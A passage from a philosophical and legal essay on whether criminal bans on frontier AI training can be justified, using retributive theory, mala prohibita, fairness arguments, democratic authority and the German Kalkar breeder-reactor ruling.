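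McKinnon denies that a danger to the whole species is comparable to the danger of driving. Drivers expose each other to roughly the same risk, and a pedestrian today may be a driver tomorrow. Most people cannot expose an AI company to a risk of extinction in return. The comparison with driving therefore defeats a claim against being exposed to any risk at all, but not a claim against a grave and one-sided risk. Whether AI development imposes such a risk depends on how large the danger is.

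Another reply is that a single developer adds little to a danger that others would create anyway. McKinnon accepts something like this about climate change, since she thinks ordinary people who emit greenhouse gases in their daily lives do nothing wrong, even though their emissions together could be catastrophic. But she doesn't extend this to people with unusual influence over events. The reply might cover a junior engineer, whose contribution to a model is tiny, but it is much harder to apply to the company that employs her. Häggström also warns that even small risks accumulate when many companies release one model after another.

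The defence that "someone else will do it" is weaker still. A burglar can't excuse himself by saying that another burglar was on his way to the same house. Häggström says that this attitude explains the companies' behaviour without excusing it. He compares it to always betraying one's partner in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do worse if both betray than if neither does. Douglas and colleagues accept that people may escape blame if they were not free to choose, so extreme competitive pressure might be a partial excuse. But a company that would lose customers by stopping is still free to stop. The defence also has little force against a ban that binds every developer, since all rivals would have to stop too, except those beyond the law's reach.

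Developers can also point out that informed people disagree about the danger. Häggström puts the current risk of extinction in double-digit percentages but admits that others may contest this. Even if he is right, a developer who has studied the evidence and sincerely concludes that the risk is negligible has an excuse, like the nurse. Some philosophers would go further and say that she acts permissibly, because they judge an act by the evidence available at the time. On both views she must have good grounds for her belief, and it isn't enough that the belief is convenient.

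Häggström thinks the heads of the leading companies can't use this defence. Altman spoke repeatedly in 2023 about "lights out for all of us" as the worst case, Dario Amodei put the risk at between 10 and 25 per cent, and both signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. This is a fair point about them, but other developers haven't made such statements and may not agree with them. Oddly, the developers who worry least therefore have the best excuse, provided they have examined the risks carefully.

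Finally, some developers believe they are making the world safer. As Häggström tells it, the founders of DeepMind wanted to create superintelligence to benefit humanity. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. If a company does reduce the total danger, its work is permissible and perhaps admirable, like the speeding driver's. If it is mistaken but has good grounds for its belief, it has an excuse. The history is not very encouraging, because each new company that set out to make the race safer also added a competitor to it.

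### Wrong even if safe

All the objections so far would weaken if the technology could be made safe. Leon Kass, an American bioethicist, raised a different kind of objection to human cloning in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998). In a passage quoted by Econlib (2009), he calls repugnance "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" and says that reason can't fully articulate this wisdom. He asks whether anyone can give an argument adequate to the horror of father-daughter incest, even with consent, or of eating human flesh, or of murder. He thinks that the lack of such an argument wouldn't make the horror suspect.

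Kass also made more ordinary arguments against cloning. *Reproduction*, a set of university class notes (Pecorino, 2002), lists three: cloning distorts the cloned person's sense of identity, turns procreation into manufacture, and encourages parents to treat children as property. All three would apply even to a perfectly healthy clone, so Kass regarded cloning as wrong in itself (*malum in se*) and wanted the law to treat it that way. He later urged Congress, in *Preventing a Brave New World*, to pass a bill banning it, partly to gain some control over technologies that he thought threatened a "post-human" future.

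The appeal to repugnance is the weakest part of this argument. Murder doesn't belong on Kass's list, since anyone can explain without mentioning disgust that it violates the victim's right to live. Disgust matters most where there is no obvious victim, and in those cases it has a bad record. Many white Americans were once disgusted by marriages between black and white people. Disgust may sometimes be a sign of wisdom, but we need an argument to tell wisdom from prejudice, and a legislature could then rely on that argument instead.

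Kass's idea returned in 2026 in a debate about AI. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank better known for defending free markets, set up a council of 19 scholars and practitioners. According to the institute's *AI Ethics Council* page, the council was modeled on the presidential bioethics council that Kass had chaired. In *Offloading Ourselves*, the council's founding document, Boyd treats the gut reactions of ordinary citizens as a good starting point. He describes a pastor who admits that an AI wrote his sermon, and an artificial lover that tells the user he must pay for more affection. Boyd is more cautious than Kass, saying that such feelings "may provoke more than they prove" and taking no position on how society as a whole should respond. But according to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*, it isn't hard to see how someone could use the council's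 arguments to support a ban on superintelligence.

Most of Boyd's examples concern what people do with AI rather than how companies train it. They would make a better case for keeping artificial companions away from children than for limiting training compute. The same model might write a pastor's sermon and help a blind student with her mathematics, a use Boyd welcomes. He comes closest to supporting the proposed bans when he objects to AI builders who openly want a superior intelligence to replace humanity. Training a model for that purpose may well be wrong in itself, but that reason doesn't apply to a colleague who trains the same model in the hope of curing cancer.

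Boyd also rejects the argument that AI must be neutral because people can use it for good or ill. He is right, since some kinds of AI may encourage people to live badly. But this is a different sense of "neutral", because a technology can have bad tendencies even if building it wrongs nobody. A state that banned it for those tendencies would also rely on a disputed view of how people should live, which many liberals think the state may not do.

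### Three meanings of "neutral"

The claim that AI development is morally neutral, in its plainest sense, means that the work is not wrong. This is hard to defend because it requires showing either that the danger is as ordinary as the danger a driver poses or that the developers reduce it overall, and experts haven't settled either question. Defending it also requires answering Häggström's complaint that nobody asked the public.

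A person could instead mean that the work is wrong but excusable. That concedes too much, because it would make the work a *malum in se* even if the developers were blameless, and a state would then have much the same reason to ban it as it has to ban drunk driving. The excuse also wouldn't last, since a developer who has seen good evidence of danger can't plead ignorance afterwards, just as the nurse can't once she knows about the label.

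The remaining possible meaning is that no one has shown the work to be wrong by standards that citizens share. Nearly everyone agrees that people must not recklessly endanger others. They don't agree that AI developers are doing so, because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, whether a given company makes it less likely, how the public could consent, and how much danger is worth accepting. On the last point, Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would tolerate a 2 per cent chance of extinction because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other threats. On this meaning, Häggström may be completely right that development is wrong, but a legislature can't yet take that for granted in the way it can take for granted that murder is wrong.

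That modest claim is enough to make bans hard to justify. A legislature that wants to stop a careful developer can't simply tell her that she is doing wrong, because she can reasonably deny it. It needs a reason that holds whether or not she is right about her own conduct, since a ban based entirely on her wrongdoing would lose its justification if she were innocent. The modest claim is also the easiest to defend, because it requires only that reasonable people disagree, as they plainly do, and not proof that the developers are innocent.

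Slavery was wrong in 1850 even though white Americans did not agree that it was, which is a reason to worry about letting shared standards decide. But the modest claim is only about what a state may assume when it justifies a law, and it doesn't clear anyone of wrongdoing. The disagreement about slavery also differed from the one about AI, because slavery's defenders denied enslaved people the rights they claimed for themselves. People on both sides of the AI debate can accept that every life counts and still disagree about whether the work endangers lives. If the evidence of danger became as clear as the evidence on drunk driving, that disagreement would mostly disappear, and the most dangerous projects would no longer be neutral even in this modest sense.

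## Why do retributive theories of punishment struggle with such bans?

A legislature may have good reason to stop AI developers even if it can't assume they are doing wrong. But retributivists hold that the state may punish people because, and only as far as, they deserve it for doing wrong. They can easily justify punishing murderers, since murder would be wrong without any law against it. They have more trouble justifying prison for a developer who breaks a ban on AI development, because the ban may be the only reason to think the developer did anything wrong.

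The retributive argument against punishing them has four steps:

1. A court that convicts someone condemns what she did.
2. Condemning what she did is just only if it was morally wrong.
3. Breaking a *malum prohibitum* is not wrong apart from the law.
4. Therefore, punishing someone for breaking a *malum prohibitum* is unjust.

In support of the first two steps, Lee and Sarch describe a conviction as society's strongest condemnation, which is neither deserved nor accurate unless the conduct really was wrong. Duff thinks legislators owe the public two kinds of truthfulness: they must believe that the conduct they criminalize is wrong, and they must be right about it. If Congress sincerely but mistakenly believed that all frontier AI training was wrong and banned it, the courts would still condemn people falsely.

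Pearce (2020), in *Evaluating Wrongness Constraints on Criminalisation*, lists some reasons, independent of condemnation, not to criminalise permissible conduct. Prison is a severe hardship, and inflicting it on an innocent person seems unjust even if nobody thinks worse of her afterwards. Respect for people's autonomy also counts against criminalising what they may permissibly do.

The Heritage Foundation, a think tank, argues in *Retribution and Overcriminalization* that too many US federal offences cover "morally innocuous" conduct, and that punishment without a firm basis in retribution is unjust. Here retributivism supports a shorter list of crimes, though people often associate it with long sentences.

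However, step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. Step 3 concerns what is wrong apart from the law, but the people in step 4 acted when there was a law, which may have made their conduct wrong, as with the one-way street. To reach step 4, a retributivist has to add that the law didn't make their conduct wrong. Most of the philosophical work on *mala prohibita* is about whether, and how, laws do this.

### A safe training run

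Suppose a country bans AI training runs above a certain size, and an engineer called Ines completes one anyway. She knows about the ban and thinks it is a mistake. She has strong evidence beforehand that her model will be harmless, and she turns out to be right. She does not steal from, lie to or hurt anyone.

No real developer has the kind of assurance Ines has, because nobody can yet offer it about a frontier model. A real developer who defied the ban might expose others to grave risk, and a court could condemn her for that without relying on the ban. But if Ines did wrong, the ban must be part of what made her act wrong.

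Whether the state may make her a criminal depends partly on how one understands the wrongfulness constraint, the principle that legislatures may make conduct a crime only if it is morally wrong. Several leading philosophers of criminal law accept this principle but understand it differently. Michael Moore believes that the function of criminal law is to give culpable wrongdoers the punishment they deserve, so wrongdoing is the only good reason to make anything a crime. Duff also treats wrongdoing as a reason to create crimes, but only if the wrong is "public", meaning that it concerns people as fellow citizens. He cares more about calling wrongdoers to account than about making them suffer.

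Douglas Husak is more concerned with limiting the state. In *Six Questions About Overcriminalization*, Husak (2023) defines criminal law as the body of law that subjects people to punishment, and punishment as deliberately imposing a stigmatising deprivation. A state that punishes people who have done nothing wrong treats them unjustly, even if the punishment serves a useful purpose. Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch allow the state more practical reasons for creating a crime. As Pearce explains their position, a legislature can make it a crime to ignore a licence rule because this is the best way to keep the licensing scheme working. The courts can then condemn people who break the rule, if breaking it is wrong by then.

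Pearce also distinguishes three versions of the constraint by strictness. On the strong version, conduct must be wrong independently of any law before a legislature may make it a crime. On the moderate version, which is Duff's, it must be wrong independently of the criminal law, but other laws may help make it wrong. The weak version, which Pearce prefers, requires only that the conduct be wrong once it is a crime, and the criminal law may be part of what makes it wrong.

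His example is an employer who pays slightly less than the minimum wage. Without a minimum wage law, the employer may be doing nothing wrong, so on the strong version the state could never make underpayment a crime. The strong version would protect Ines completely, but it would also protect many tax evaders, which is a serious objection to it. Its defenders can answer this objection by arguing that most regulatory crimes were already wrong before the law banned them. Susan Dimock, whom Pearce quotes, finds it hard to believe that endangering other road users or selling unfit products would be innocent without a criminal law. She is surely right about those cases, but Ines endangered nobody. On the other two versions, the state may punish Ines only if the ban made it wrong for her to carry out the run.

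### Settling a vague duty

Some laws make a vague moral duty precise. Everyone has a duty not to damage the environment, but whether leaving rubbish in a particular place damages it depends on where the authorities have built sites to contain the pollution. Once those sites exist, dumping rubbish elsewhere is wrong, and the law is part of the reason. Pearce compares this to Kant's distinction between imperfect duties, which leave people some choice about how to fulfil them, and perfect duties, which require a specific act. Legislators can't make just any conduct wrong in this way. They couldn't make it wrong to admire the view, for example, because people have no existing duty for such a law to make precise.

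AI developers plausibly have a vague duty not to put others in grave danger, and a limit on training compute is one way to make it precise. The limit gives most of them a good reason to stop, because they don't know whether their next model will be dangerous, and a company that expects to earn billions from it is not a reliable judge. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that people ought to follow an authority when doing so helps them act on reasons they already have better than following their own judgment would. A competent regulator might have that kind of authority over a company rushing to build its next model.

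Ines is a difficult exception, since her judgment was good and she would have fulfilled the vague duty without the ban. A defender of the ban can reply that a reckless engineer might feel just as sure of herself. That is a strong reason to bind everyone by the same rule, but it doesn't show that Ines, who had the evidence and was right, did wrong by breaking it.

Pearce's discussion of the minimum wage suggests a better reply. He says that an employer who underpays his workers frustrates a public project of raising living standards, both by what he does and by what it symbolises, even if his wages aren't low enough to count as exploitation. Ines might also frustrate a public project without endangering anyone, depending on what the project is. She does so if the public wants to halt all large training runs while it decides what to do, but not if it only wants to prevent dangerous models and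 hers is safe. The temporary pause in the Sanders–Casar bill resembles a general halt, because it would last until a new department had staff and rules. It would therefore give a developer a reason to wait even if her own model were safe.

### Coordination and self-defence

Laws also solve coordination problems, in which people need a common rule more than they need any particular rule. It hardly matters whether a country drives on the left or the right, but once it has chosen, a driver on the other side may kill someone. Breaking the ban is not wrong in this way, because nobody's safety depended on Ines following the same rule as everyone else, and her training run didn't interfere with anyone else's.

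In the AI race, by contrast, each company might prefer that all of them stop but doesn't want to stop alone. Victor Tadros's example of a ban on carrying knives is closer to this. Tadros argues that carrying a knife may be innocent self-defence as long as many other people carry one. If a criminal ban disarms most of them, the knife gives its owner little extra protection and still frightens and endangers others, so carrying it becomes wrong. In his example, milder regulation would not disarm enough people but the threat of punishment does, so the criminal law helps to create the wrong it punishes.

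AI companies offer a similar excuse when they point to less careful rivals, and an effective ban would take it away. This matters a good deal for a company whose work is risky, but much less for Ines, who never needed an excuse. Losing an excuse for endangering people doesn't make someone a wrongdoer if she wasn't endangering them.

### Fairness to those who obey

Suppose Ines's rivals obeyed the ban. They cancelled their training runs, let expensive chips sit idle and lost customers, while she carried on and gained a lead of several months. She owes that lead to their obedience, and they can reasonably call her a cheat even if her model is safe.

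Philosophers call the principle behind this complaint fair play. It requires people who benefit from others' restraint in a shared scheme to exercise the same restraint. Pearce uses it to improve the example of the knives. He points out that a ban takes time to work, and that people who disarm early give up some protection while others are still armed. Someone who keeps his knife during this period may have a reason to carry it for self-defence, but he is also free-riding on those who disarmed. Pearce thinks this unfairness can outweigh the self-defence reason, because the chance of being attacked is small.

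This reply comes closest so far to explaining what Ines did wrong, but it doesn't apply equally to everyone who might break the ban. If she had trained the model out of curiosity and then deleted it, it would be hard to say what she had taken from anybody. The philosopher A. John Simmons objected to fair play in general, arguing that people owe restraint only for benefits they have willingly accepted, not for those they can't avoid. Ines can't avoid sharing in whatever safety the ban provides. But if she sold the model, she chose to exploit her competitors' absence from the market, so his objection doesn't help her much.

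Fairness may also require people to reassure one another. In *Mala Prohibita, the Wrongfulness Constraint, and the Problem of Overcriminalization*, Youngjae Lee (2022) considers a motorist who has made sure that his car is safe but skips the official inspection. Lee suggests that he may not have done his fair share, which could include displaying a certificate so that other people know the car is safe. Ines's neighbours also have no way of knowing that she is as careful as she thinks she is. Unlike the motorist, however, Ines can't get a certificate, because the state has banned her work instead of inspecting it. The argument therefore supports a licensing scheme better than a ban. It could still support a ban while nobody knows how to certify a frontier model, since the only way to reassure the neighbours would be not to train one.

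Pearce also argues that people have a duty to join a collective solution only if there is reason to expect it to work, a condition that could be decisive for AI. He imagines religious leaders who try to end knife crime by praying for those who carry knives and threatening them with punishment in the afterlife. The few who disarm in response can't complain that everyone else is treating them unfairly, because their sacrifice was never likely to make anyone safer.

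If one country bans large training runs and companies elsewhere carry on, its own developers may see the ban in much the same way. A national ban could still work to some extent, by slowing the leading companies or making a treaty more likely. But Ines would have a much stronger duty of fairness under a treaty that stopped all the leading developers than under a national ban that only moved the race abroad. Whether she acts wrongly therefore depends partly on diplomacy, which she does not control.

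### A general duty to obey

If everyone has a moral duty to obey the law, then Ines did wrong simply by breaking it. *Legal Obligation and the Criminal Law* (2020) illustrates the idea with murder. People already have a moral obligation not to murder, and the law against it is supposed to add a political obligation to obey. Ines would have only the political obligation.

A general duty to obey the law would apply to every law, including pointless ones. Pearce observes that the wrongfulness constraint would then rule out nothing, since any conduct would become wrong as soon as a legislature banned it. He also says that few philosophers now defend such an unconditional duty, although some, including Thomas Christiano, think that properly democratic laws create one. Pearce doubts that people have a duty to obey even democratic laws that fail badly by their own standards or enforce moral views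 that other reasonable citizens dispute. He gives the ban on drug possession as an example of both faults. A ban on AI development to prevent a catastrophe would not enforce a disputed moral view in that way, but it might well fail by its own standards.

The duty is also hard to apply to people who don't know the law. Husak thinks it unreasonable to expect ordinary citizens to know more than a tiny fraction of the laws that apply to them, and someone who has never heard of a rule can't have decided to defy it. This is a smaller problem for AI than for most regulation, because companies that can afford frontier training can also afford lawyers. This objection might still protect a junior engineer who didn't know how large her employer's training run was.

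Even if Ines had a duty to obey the ban and knew it, breaking it would be only a minor wrong, the same kind a driver commits by ignoring a one-way sign on an empty street. That may be enough for some blame, but the blame would not reflect the dangers that made the ban seem important.

Legislators also couldn't use the duty to obey the law as their reason for passing the ban, since nobody can disobey a law that doesn't yet exist. Pearce calls creating wrongs to condemn them the "penal equivalent of laughing at your own jokes", and Tadros thinks it would be very odd to make something a crime in order to make it wrong.

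### Duff's three steps

Duff's account of *mala prohibita* is more demanding. The state must first have a good reason to regulate the activity, and citizens must then have good reason to obey the regulation. Finally, breaking it must be a public wrong, which gives the state a reason to make the breach a crime. The order matters because Duff requires the conduct to be wrong before the criminal law prohibits it, though not before any law does. In Duff's example, tax law settles what each person owes, evading the tax breaches a civic duty, and the criminal law can then condemn the evasion.

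Ines can concede that the state has a good reason to regulate AI, since the possible catastrophes are serious even if her own model isn't dangerous. The remaining question is whether she has a reason to obey. Duff says that breaking a regulation is wrong if the regulation is well designed to serve the common good and imposes a burden that citizens can properly be expected to accept as part of their civic duty. Taxes are easy to defend as such a burden because they take a share of almost everyone's income, while a ban on frontier AI takes away the whole occupation of a small number of people. They may still have to accept it, but the government needs to show that the ban is aimed at a real danger and that a much lighter restriction would not be enough.

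Duff's reply to Tadros shows how Ines's trial might go. Duff says that once a regulation bans carrying knives, anyone who carries one commits a presumptive wrong, meaning one that calls for a justification. Someone who reasonably needs the knife for self-defence can offer that as her justification. Ines might similarly plead that she trained her model in an emergency, perhaps to find a treatment during a deadly epidemic. A court would find it much harder to accept a plea that her run was safe, because the ban is meant to stop developers from going ahead on the strength of their own safety assessments, as she did.

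The idea of a public wrong is the weakest part of the account. In Duff (2019), *Criminal Law, Civil Order and Public Wrongs*, a wrong is public if it violates the "civil order", the goals and values around which a political community organises its common life. Duff admits that this principle is very thin and leaves most decisions about what counts as a public wrong to democratic debate. Edwards and Simester (2017), in *What's Public About Crime?*, think we would do better without the idea. They argue that if "public wrong" means a wrong that officials ought to punish, then to call Ines's breach a public wrong is merely to assert that officials ought to punish her. Duff avoids this circularity by appealing to the community's defining values, but we then have to identify which value Ines violated. Safety is a poor candidate because she endangered no one. Respect for fair collective decisions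 is a better one, but relying on it returns the argument to fairness and the duty to obey.

Duff's order of steps is also hard to follow when a ban needs criminal sanctions to work. Pearce imagines a company that needs a licence for a profitable venture, where the largest proportionate civil fine is less than the company expects to earn by going ahead illegally. Frontier AI could easily be such a case. Even a fine of $50,000 a day, the most that Rhea faces under the American waste statute, would hardly deter a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a leading model.

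If most companies would stop only under threat of prison, a ban without that threat wouldn't work, and by Pearce's reasoning nobody would have a duty of fairness to comply with it. The conduct would become wrong at the same moment it became criminal. Pearce's weaker version of the constraint would allow the state to criminalize it, but Duff's would not, unless he could find some other wrong in breaching the regulation. Pearce's version seems more sensible for an industry in which each company is waiting to see whether the others will stop, and where weak enforcement would leave the most scrupulous companies worse off than their rivals.

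### How much does the constraint rule out?

Husak doubts that arguments like these succeed. According to Duff, Husak argued in 2005 that one cannot both accept the wrongfulness constraint and justify *mala prohibita*. In an example that Youngjae Lee quotes, Husak grants that a person who accepts a bribe does wrong, but finds it hard to see why depositing the money in a bank is a second wrong. Punishing Ines is harder to justify, since she hasn't committed a first wrong. Husak still regarded the legitimacy of *mala prohibita* as an open question in 2023.

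Lee and Sarch are more hopeful. They consider giving up the wrongfulness constraint, which would mean losing the criminal law's close connection to morality, and giving up *mala prohibita*, which would mean losing a very useful tool of regulation. They argue instead that *mala prohibita* really are wrongful, and think that a range of promising arguments, rather than a single one, can reconcile such offences with the constraint.

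That seems the right approach to such varied crimes. An employer who underpays frustrates a public project, a driver who ignores a one-way sign endangers someone, and a company that trains in secret cheats its competitors. But having several arguments doesn't guarantee that every breach is wrong. The explanation has to fit each offence, and sometimes each offender. If Ines sold her model, she probably did wrong by taking advantage of her rivals. She probably did nothing wrong if she deleted it, unless she had a duty to obey or to take part in the halt.

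Youngjae Lee finds that because there are so many ways to defend *mala prohibita* as wrongful, it is often difficult to show that committing one is not wrong. He concludes that the constraint is of limited use against the spread of criminal law. He thinks it may even be counterproductive to ask whether a crime satisfies the constraint, because this draws attention away from the worse problem that criminal laws can easily become a source of oppression even when the conduct they forbid is wrong.

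This suggests that retributivists will rarely be able to veto a ban, but it helps the ban's supporters less than they might think. If a clever lawyer can find some wrong in almost any breach, finding one in Ines's does little to show that the state should imprison her. A government could also satisfy the constraint and still use the law selectively against companies it disliked.

But Lee's conclusion may be too pessimistic about how much the constraint can help a legislature that takes it seriously. The arguments that Ines did wrong all depend on whether the ban is likely to work, whether rivals are obeying it, what public project it serves, and how heavy a burden it imposes. Legislators can change most of these. Even if the constraint seldom forbids a ban altogether, it gives them a reason to design one that a conscientious developer would have a duty to obey.

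### Theories without the constraint

Some theorists would rather drop the wrongfulness constraint than look for a wrong in every regulatory offence. Vincent Chiao, in *Criminal Law in the Age of the Administrative State* (2018), treats criminal law as a way of supporting public institutions by securing people's cooperation with them. On this view, tax collectors and criminal courts are part of the same enterprise, and we should judge both by the principles that apply to public institutions generally. Duff places Chiao in a recent reaction against theories that critics say moralise criminal law too much.

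Chiao's approach makes Ines's case much simpler. The court would need to decide whether the institution that regulates AI deserves support, and whether threatening people like Ines with punishment is a justifiable way to support it. It wouldn't need to find anything that was wrong independently of the ban. If the regulator prevents catastrophes and can't do so without that threat, the court already has the main reason to convict her. This approach fits how modern states use criminal law in tax, finance and environmental protection.

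Consequentialists also have little trouble with such bans. They regard punishment as a harm that the state may inflict only to prevent greater harm. If imprisoning Ines deterred a reckless developer from causing a disaster, the benefit could be enormous, whatever she deserved. On this view, one engineer's suffering matters very little compared with even a small chance of human extinction.

The familiar objection is that the same calculation could justify convicting an engineer who had never broken the ban, if everyone believed she had. Consequentialists usually answer that such frauds come to light and that people then stop trusting the courts. They have similar reasons to respect the wrongfulness constraint. Pearce mentions that punishing permissible conduct may make punishment less effective and damage respect for the law. These reasons are good in ordinary circumstances, but a frightened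 government would set them aside when it thought human survival was at stake, which is when an innocent defendant would need them most.

Chiao's theory has a different weakness. Dropping the constraint from a theory of law doesn't change what a conviction means to the public. People would still regard Ines as a criminal, and employers would still hold her record against her. Pearce imagines a legal system that imposes hardships without condemning anyone, but he notes that the hardships would need their own special justification. A state that wanted such a system would have to do more than rename its punishments. Husak counts a fine as punishment if the state intends it to stigmatise. He also warns that governments have an incentive to call a sanction non-punitive, because they can then withhold the legal protections given to criminal defendants.

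### Why there is a ban, and whom it is fair to blame

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated the general aim that justifies having a system of punishment from its distribution, meaning whom the state may punish and how severely. On this account, a state can punish to prevent harm and still refuse to punish anyone who hasn't committed an offence, even when punishing them would prevent more harm.

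Many retributivists are now what Duff calls negative retributivists. They treat innocence as a conclusive reason not to punish, but they don't think guilt is a reason to punish. Moore, a positive retributivist, disagrees because he thinks the whole purpose of criminal law is to give people what they deserve. Nobody deserved punishment for a safe training run before there was a ban, so on his theory there was no reason to make one a crime. Moore could support punishing developers who recklessly endanger others, but not banning everyone's work.

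A negative retributivist can support the ban. Its purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, and legislators can tell Ines, without accusing her of anything, that all projects must stop because nobody can reliably tell the safe ones from the dangerous ones. Wrongdoing becomes relevant only when she refuses and a prosecutor asks a court to convict her.

Hart might not have required a moral wrong even then. His rule was that the state should punish only people who have committed an offence and had a fair opportunity to obey the law. Ines knew about the ban and could have obeyed it, so she had that opportunity. As Pearce notes, Hart's definition of punishment doesn't include condemnation. But convictions do condemn people, so the judge has to be able to tell Ines truthfully what she did wrong. Hart's conditions might be enough if a conviction merely recorded that she had broken a rule and penalised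 her for it.

He can't tell Ines that she endangered humanity, because she didn't. Depending on the facts, he may be able to say that she took advantage of competitors who had stopped, or that she ignored a fair public decision which she had good reason to respect. Those wrongs are real but much smaller, and the offence should have a name that describes them, such as "training an AI model without authorisation". Sanders and Casar compare their proposed penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which suggests a much graver wrong than any Ines committed.

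## Can democratic approval justify a ban?

A judge who sentences Ines may be right that she ignored a fair public decision. That counts against her only if she had a reason to respect a decision she thought mistaken. Defenders of democratic authority say she did, because a fair democratic decision gives even those who disagree with it a reason to obey.

Suppose Ines's neighbours become convinced that her laboratory will kill everyone, and they padlock its doors. They may have the same evidence as the government and equally good reasons, but most people would say they have no right to give her orders. Duff makes a similar point about punishment in *Political Retributivism and Legal Moralism*. Vigilantes could lock up an offender in prison conditions for as long as a prison would, but unlike a court, they would not be speaking for the political community, which never authorised them. When there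 are good reasons for someone to stop Ines, a vote helps to show who may do it.

A vote also gives bad laws some authority. Duff agrees with the legal scholar Dan Markel that a law can be "dumb but not illiberal" and still have a legitimate claim on people's obedience. If the ban is merely dumb, Ines can't ignore it for that reason alone. This doesn't extend to laws that violate basic rights, because some rights hold against any majority.

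### Why obey the majority?

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from what he calls the circumstances of politics, in which people need a common policy but disagree about what it should be. AI fits this description because a country can't let each citizen follow her own opinion about superintelligence when the first company to build it decides for everyone. The country also can't leave the decision to whoever is right, since people disagree about who that is. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron argues that majority voting is the respectful way to decide because it gives each person's view as much weight as it can have without giving anyone else's view less. If Ines loses the vote, she doesn't have to change her mind, and she can campaign for repeal.

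The main weakness of this account is that fairness may not be enough to make a decision binding. Tossing a coin is fair too, and few people would feel bound by a coin toss about superintelligence. Waldron can reply that a vote, unlike a coin toss, depends on what people think. But a vote that respects everyone's opinion can still produce a terrible policy, and people facing a possible catastrophe want some assurance that the procedure also tends to produce sensible decisions.

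Thomas Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) gives a different reason to respect the count. People judge other people's interests badly and tend to favour their own, often without noticing. Each person therefore needs to be able to see that the political system treats her as an equal, and an equal vote lets everyone see this. On this view, a person who overrides a democratic law because she trusts her own judgment treats her fellow citizens as inferiors. This applies to Ines even though she was right about her model, because her neighbours couldn't know that and she gave herself an exemption they didn't have. Christiano adds that a majority loses its authority if it takes away people's votes or basic liberties, or if the same minority loses every time.

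Political influence, however, is far from equal. An AI company can hire lobbyists and a truck driver can't, so an actual law may not treat the two as equals in a way the driver could see. Under Christiano's theory, such a law has less authority, though it is hard to say how much less. This doesn't help Ines much, because the industry's money is more likely to have weakened a ban than to have produced one.

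David Estlund thinks a democratic procedure must also have some tendency to get things right. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he compares it to a jury trial. A jailer should carry out a jury's verdict even if he thinks it is mistaken, because trials do better than chance at separating the guilty from the innocent. He would have no such duty if the jurors had drawn lots. Estlund still rejects rule by experts. An expert may know better, but others can reasonably ask what makes her the boss, and no list of experts would be acceptable to every reasonable person. He thinks democracy has authority because it does better than chance and better than any other arrangement that all reasonable people could accept.

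A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 seems to support this. If voters judge independently and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each voter is right only 49 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Nobody knows which case applies to a new technology, and voters who follow the same news don't judge independently. Without relying on the theorem, Estlund makes the more modest claim that public debate helps societies avoid disasters such as famine and war.

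That claim is weakest where the danger is new. Democracies have a track record on famine, but none has had to decide about superintelligence before. Experts and companies haven't either, so Estlund's comparison of democracy with the alternatives may still hold even if nobody is very good at the task.

Joseph Raz's view makes the vote much less important. If authority comes from helping people act on reasons they already have, an unelected regulator could have more of it than a foolish parliament. Authority also varies from person to person. Raz says in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. Ines could claim to be in the same position.

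Raz would still tell most developers who make that claim to defer to the regulator. He and the democrats disagree about the rare developer who really does know better. He thinks she may go ahead, at least where nobody needs her to coordinate with others. Waldron and Christiano would answer that knowing how dangerous her model is doesn't entitle her to decide how much danger her neighbours must accept. Their answer seems better in a case that affects everyone, and a German court had to work out what it means in practice.

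### A farmer against a fast breeder

In 1972 the German authorities issued the first partial permit for a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. The reactor was a fast breeder, which turns uranium into plutonium and so produces more fuel than it consumes. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which burns on contact with air or water. Josef Maas, a farmer who lived near the site, sued to stop the project.

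The authorities had relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1959, which said nothing specific about breeder reactors. In August 1977 the higher administrative court in Münster halted the case and asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether the Act was constitutional insofar as it allowed such reactors. The Münster judges doubted that parliament had decided in 1959 to start an economy based on plutonium, since its members could hardly have foreseen the consequences.

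The Constitutional Court ruled on 8 August 1978 that parliament itself had to decide for or against nuclear power, because the decision would have far-reaching effects on citizens' freedom and their general conditions of life. The court applied a German doctrine under which parliament must make the essential decisions, especially those that affect basic rights, and may not leave them to officials.

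Maas lost, however, because the judges thought parliament had already decided. The wording of the 1959 Act covered breeders, and later parliaments had amended the Act without excluding them. But the judges added that if developments legislators could not foresee cast serious doubt on the basis of their decision, the constitution may require them to reconsider it.

Another objection was that the Act was too vague, because it required whatever precautions were necessary according to the "state of science and technology" without giving figures. The judges approved of leaving figures out, because fixed figures would soon be out of date and then protect people less. The standard was also stricter than it sounds, because the authorities had to refuse the licence if scientists considered a precaution necessary and engineers could not yet build it.

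No precaution could remove every risk. The judges said that anyone who demanded absolute certainty misunderstood the limits of human knowledge and would prevent the state from licensing almost any technology. Parliament could instead set a standard of practical reason, which required serious damage to be practically impossible as far as science could tell. All citizens had to bear the uncertainty that remained. The judges refused to replace parliament's assessment of the breeder with their own, because the law gave them no standard for making one.

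The Act also let the authorities refuse a licence to an applicant who had met every condition. The judges accepted this because of the special dangers of nuclear power. Even a competent company with a safe design therefore had no right to build a reactor. This part of the ruling bears most directly on someone like Ines.

The judges' reasoning depends on separating how likely an accident is from whether that risk is acceptable when other people will bear it. Engineers can estimate the probability, but engineering cannot establish whether it is small enough. That judgment is political, and it belongs to people whom voters can remove. The same is true of AI. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent or 10 per cent has not shown whether that risk is acceptable.

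The ruling gives no special support to bans, since it let parliament permit the breeder reactor. Nor does it show that citizens must accept whatever risk AI brings, because the judges were discussing dangers that science had practically excluded, and nobody can yet say that about the dangers of superintelligence. The duty to reconsider that the judges described would also apply to a ban, since a limit on training compute that made sense in 2026 might no longer make sense in 2031.

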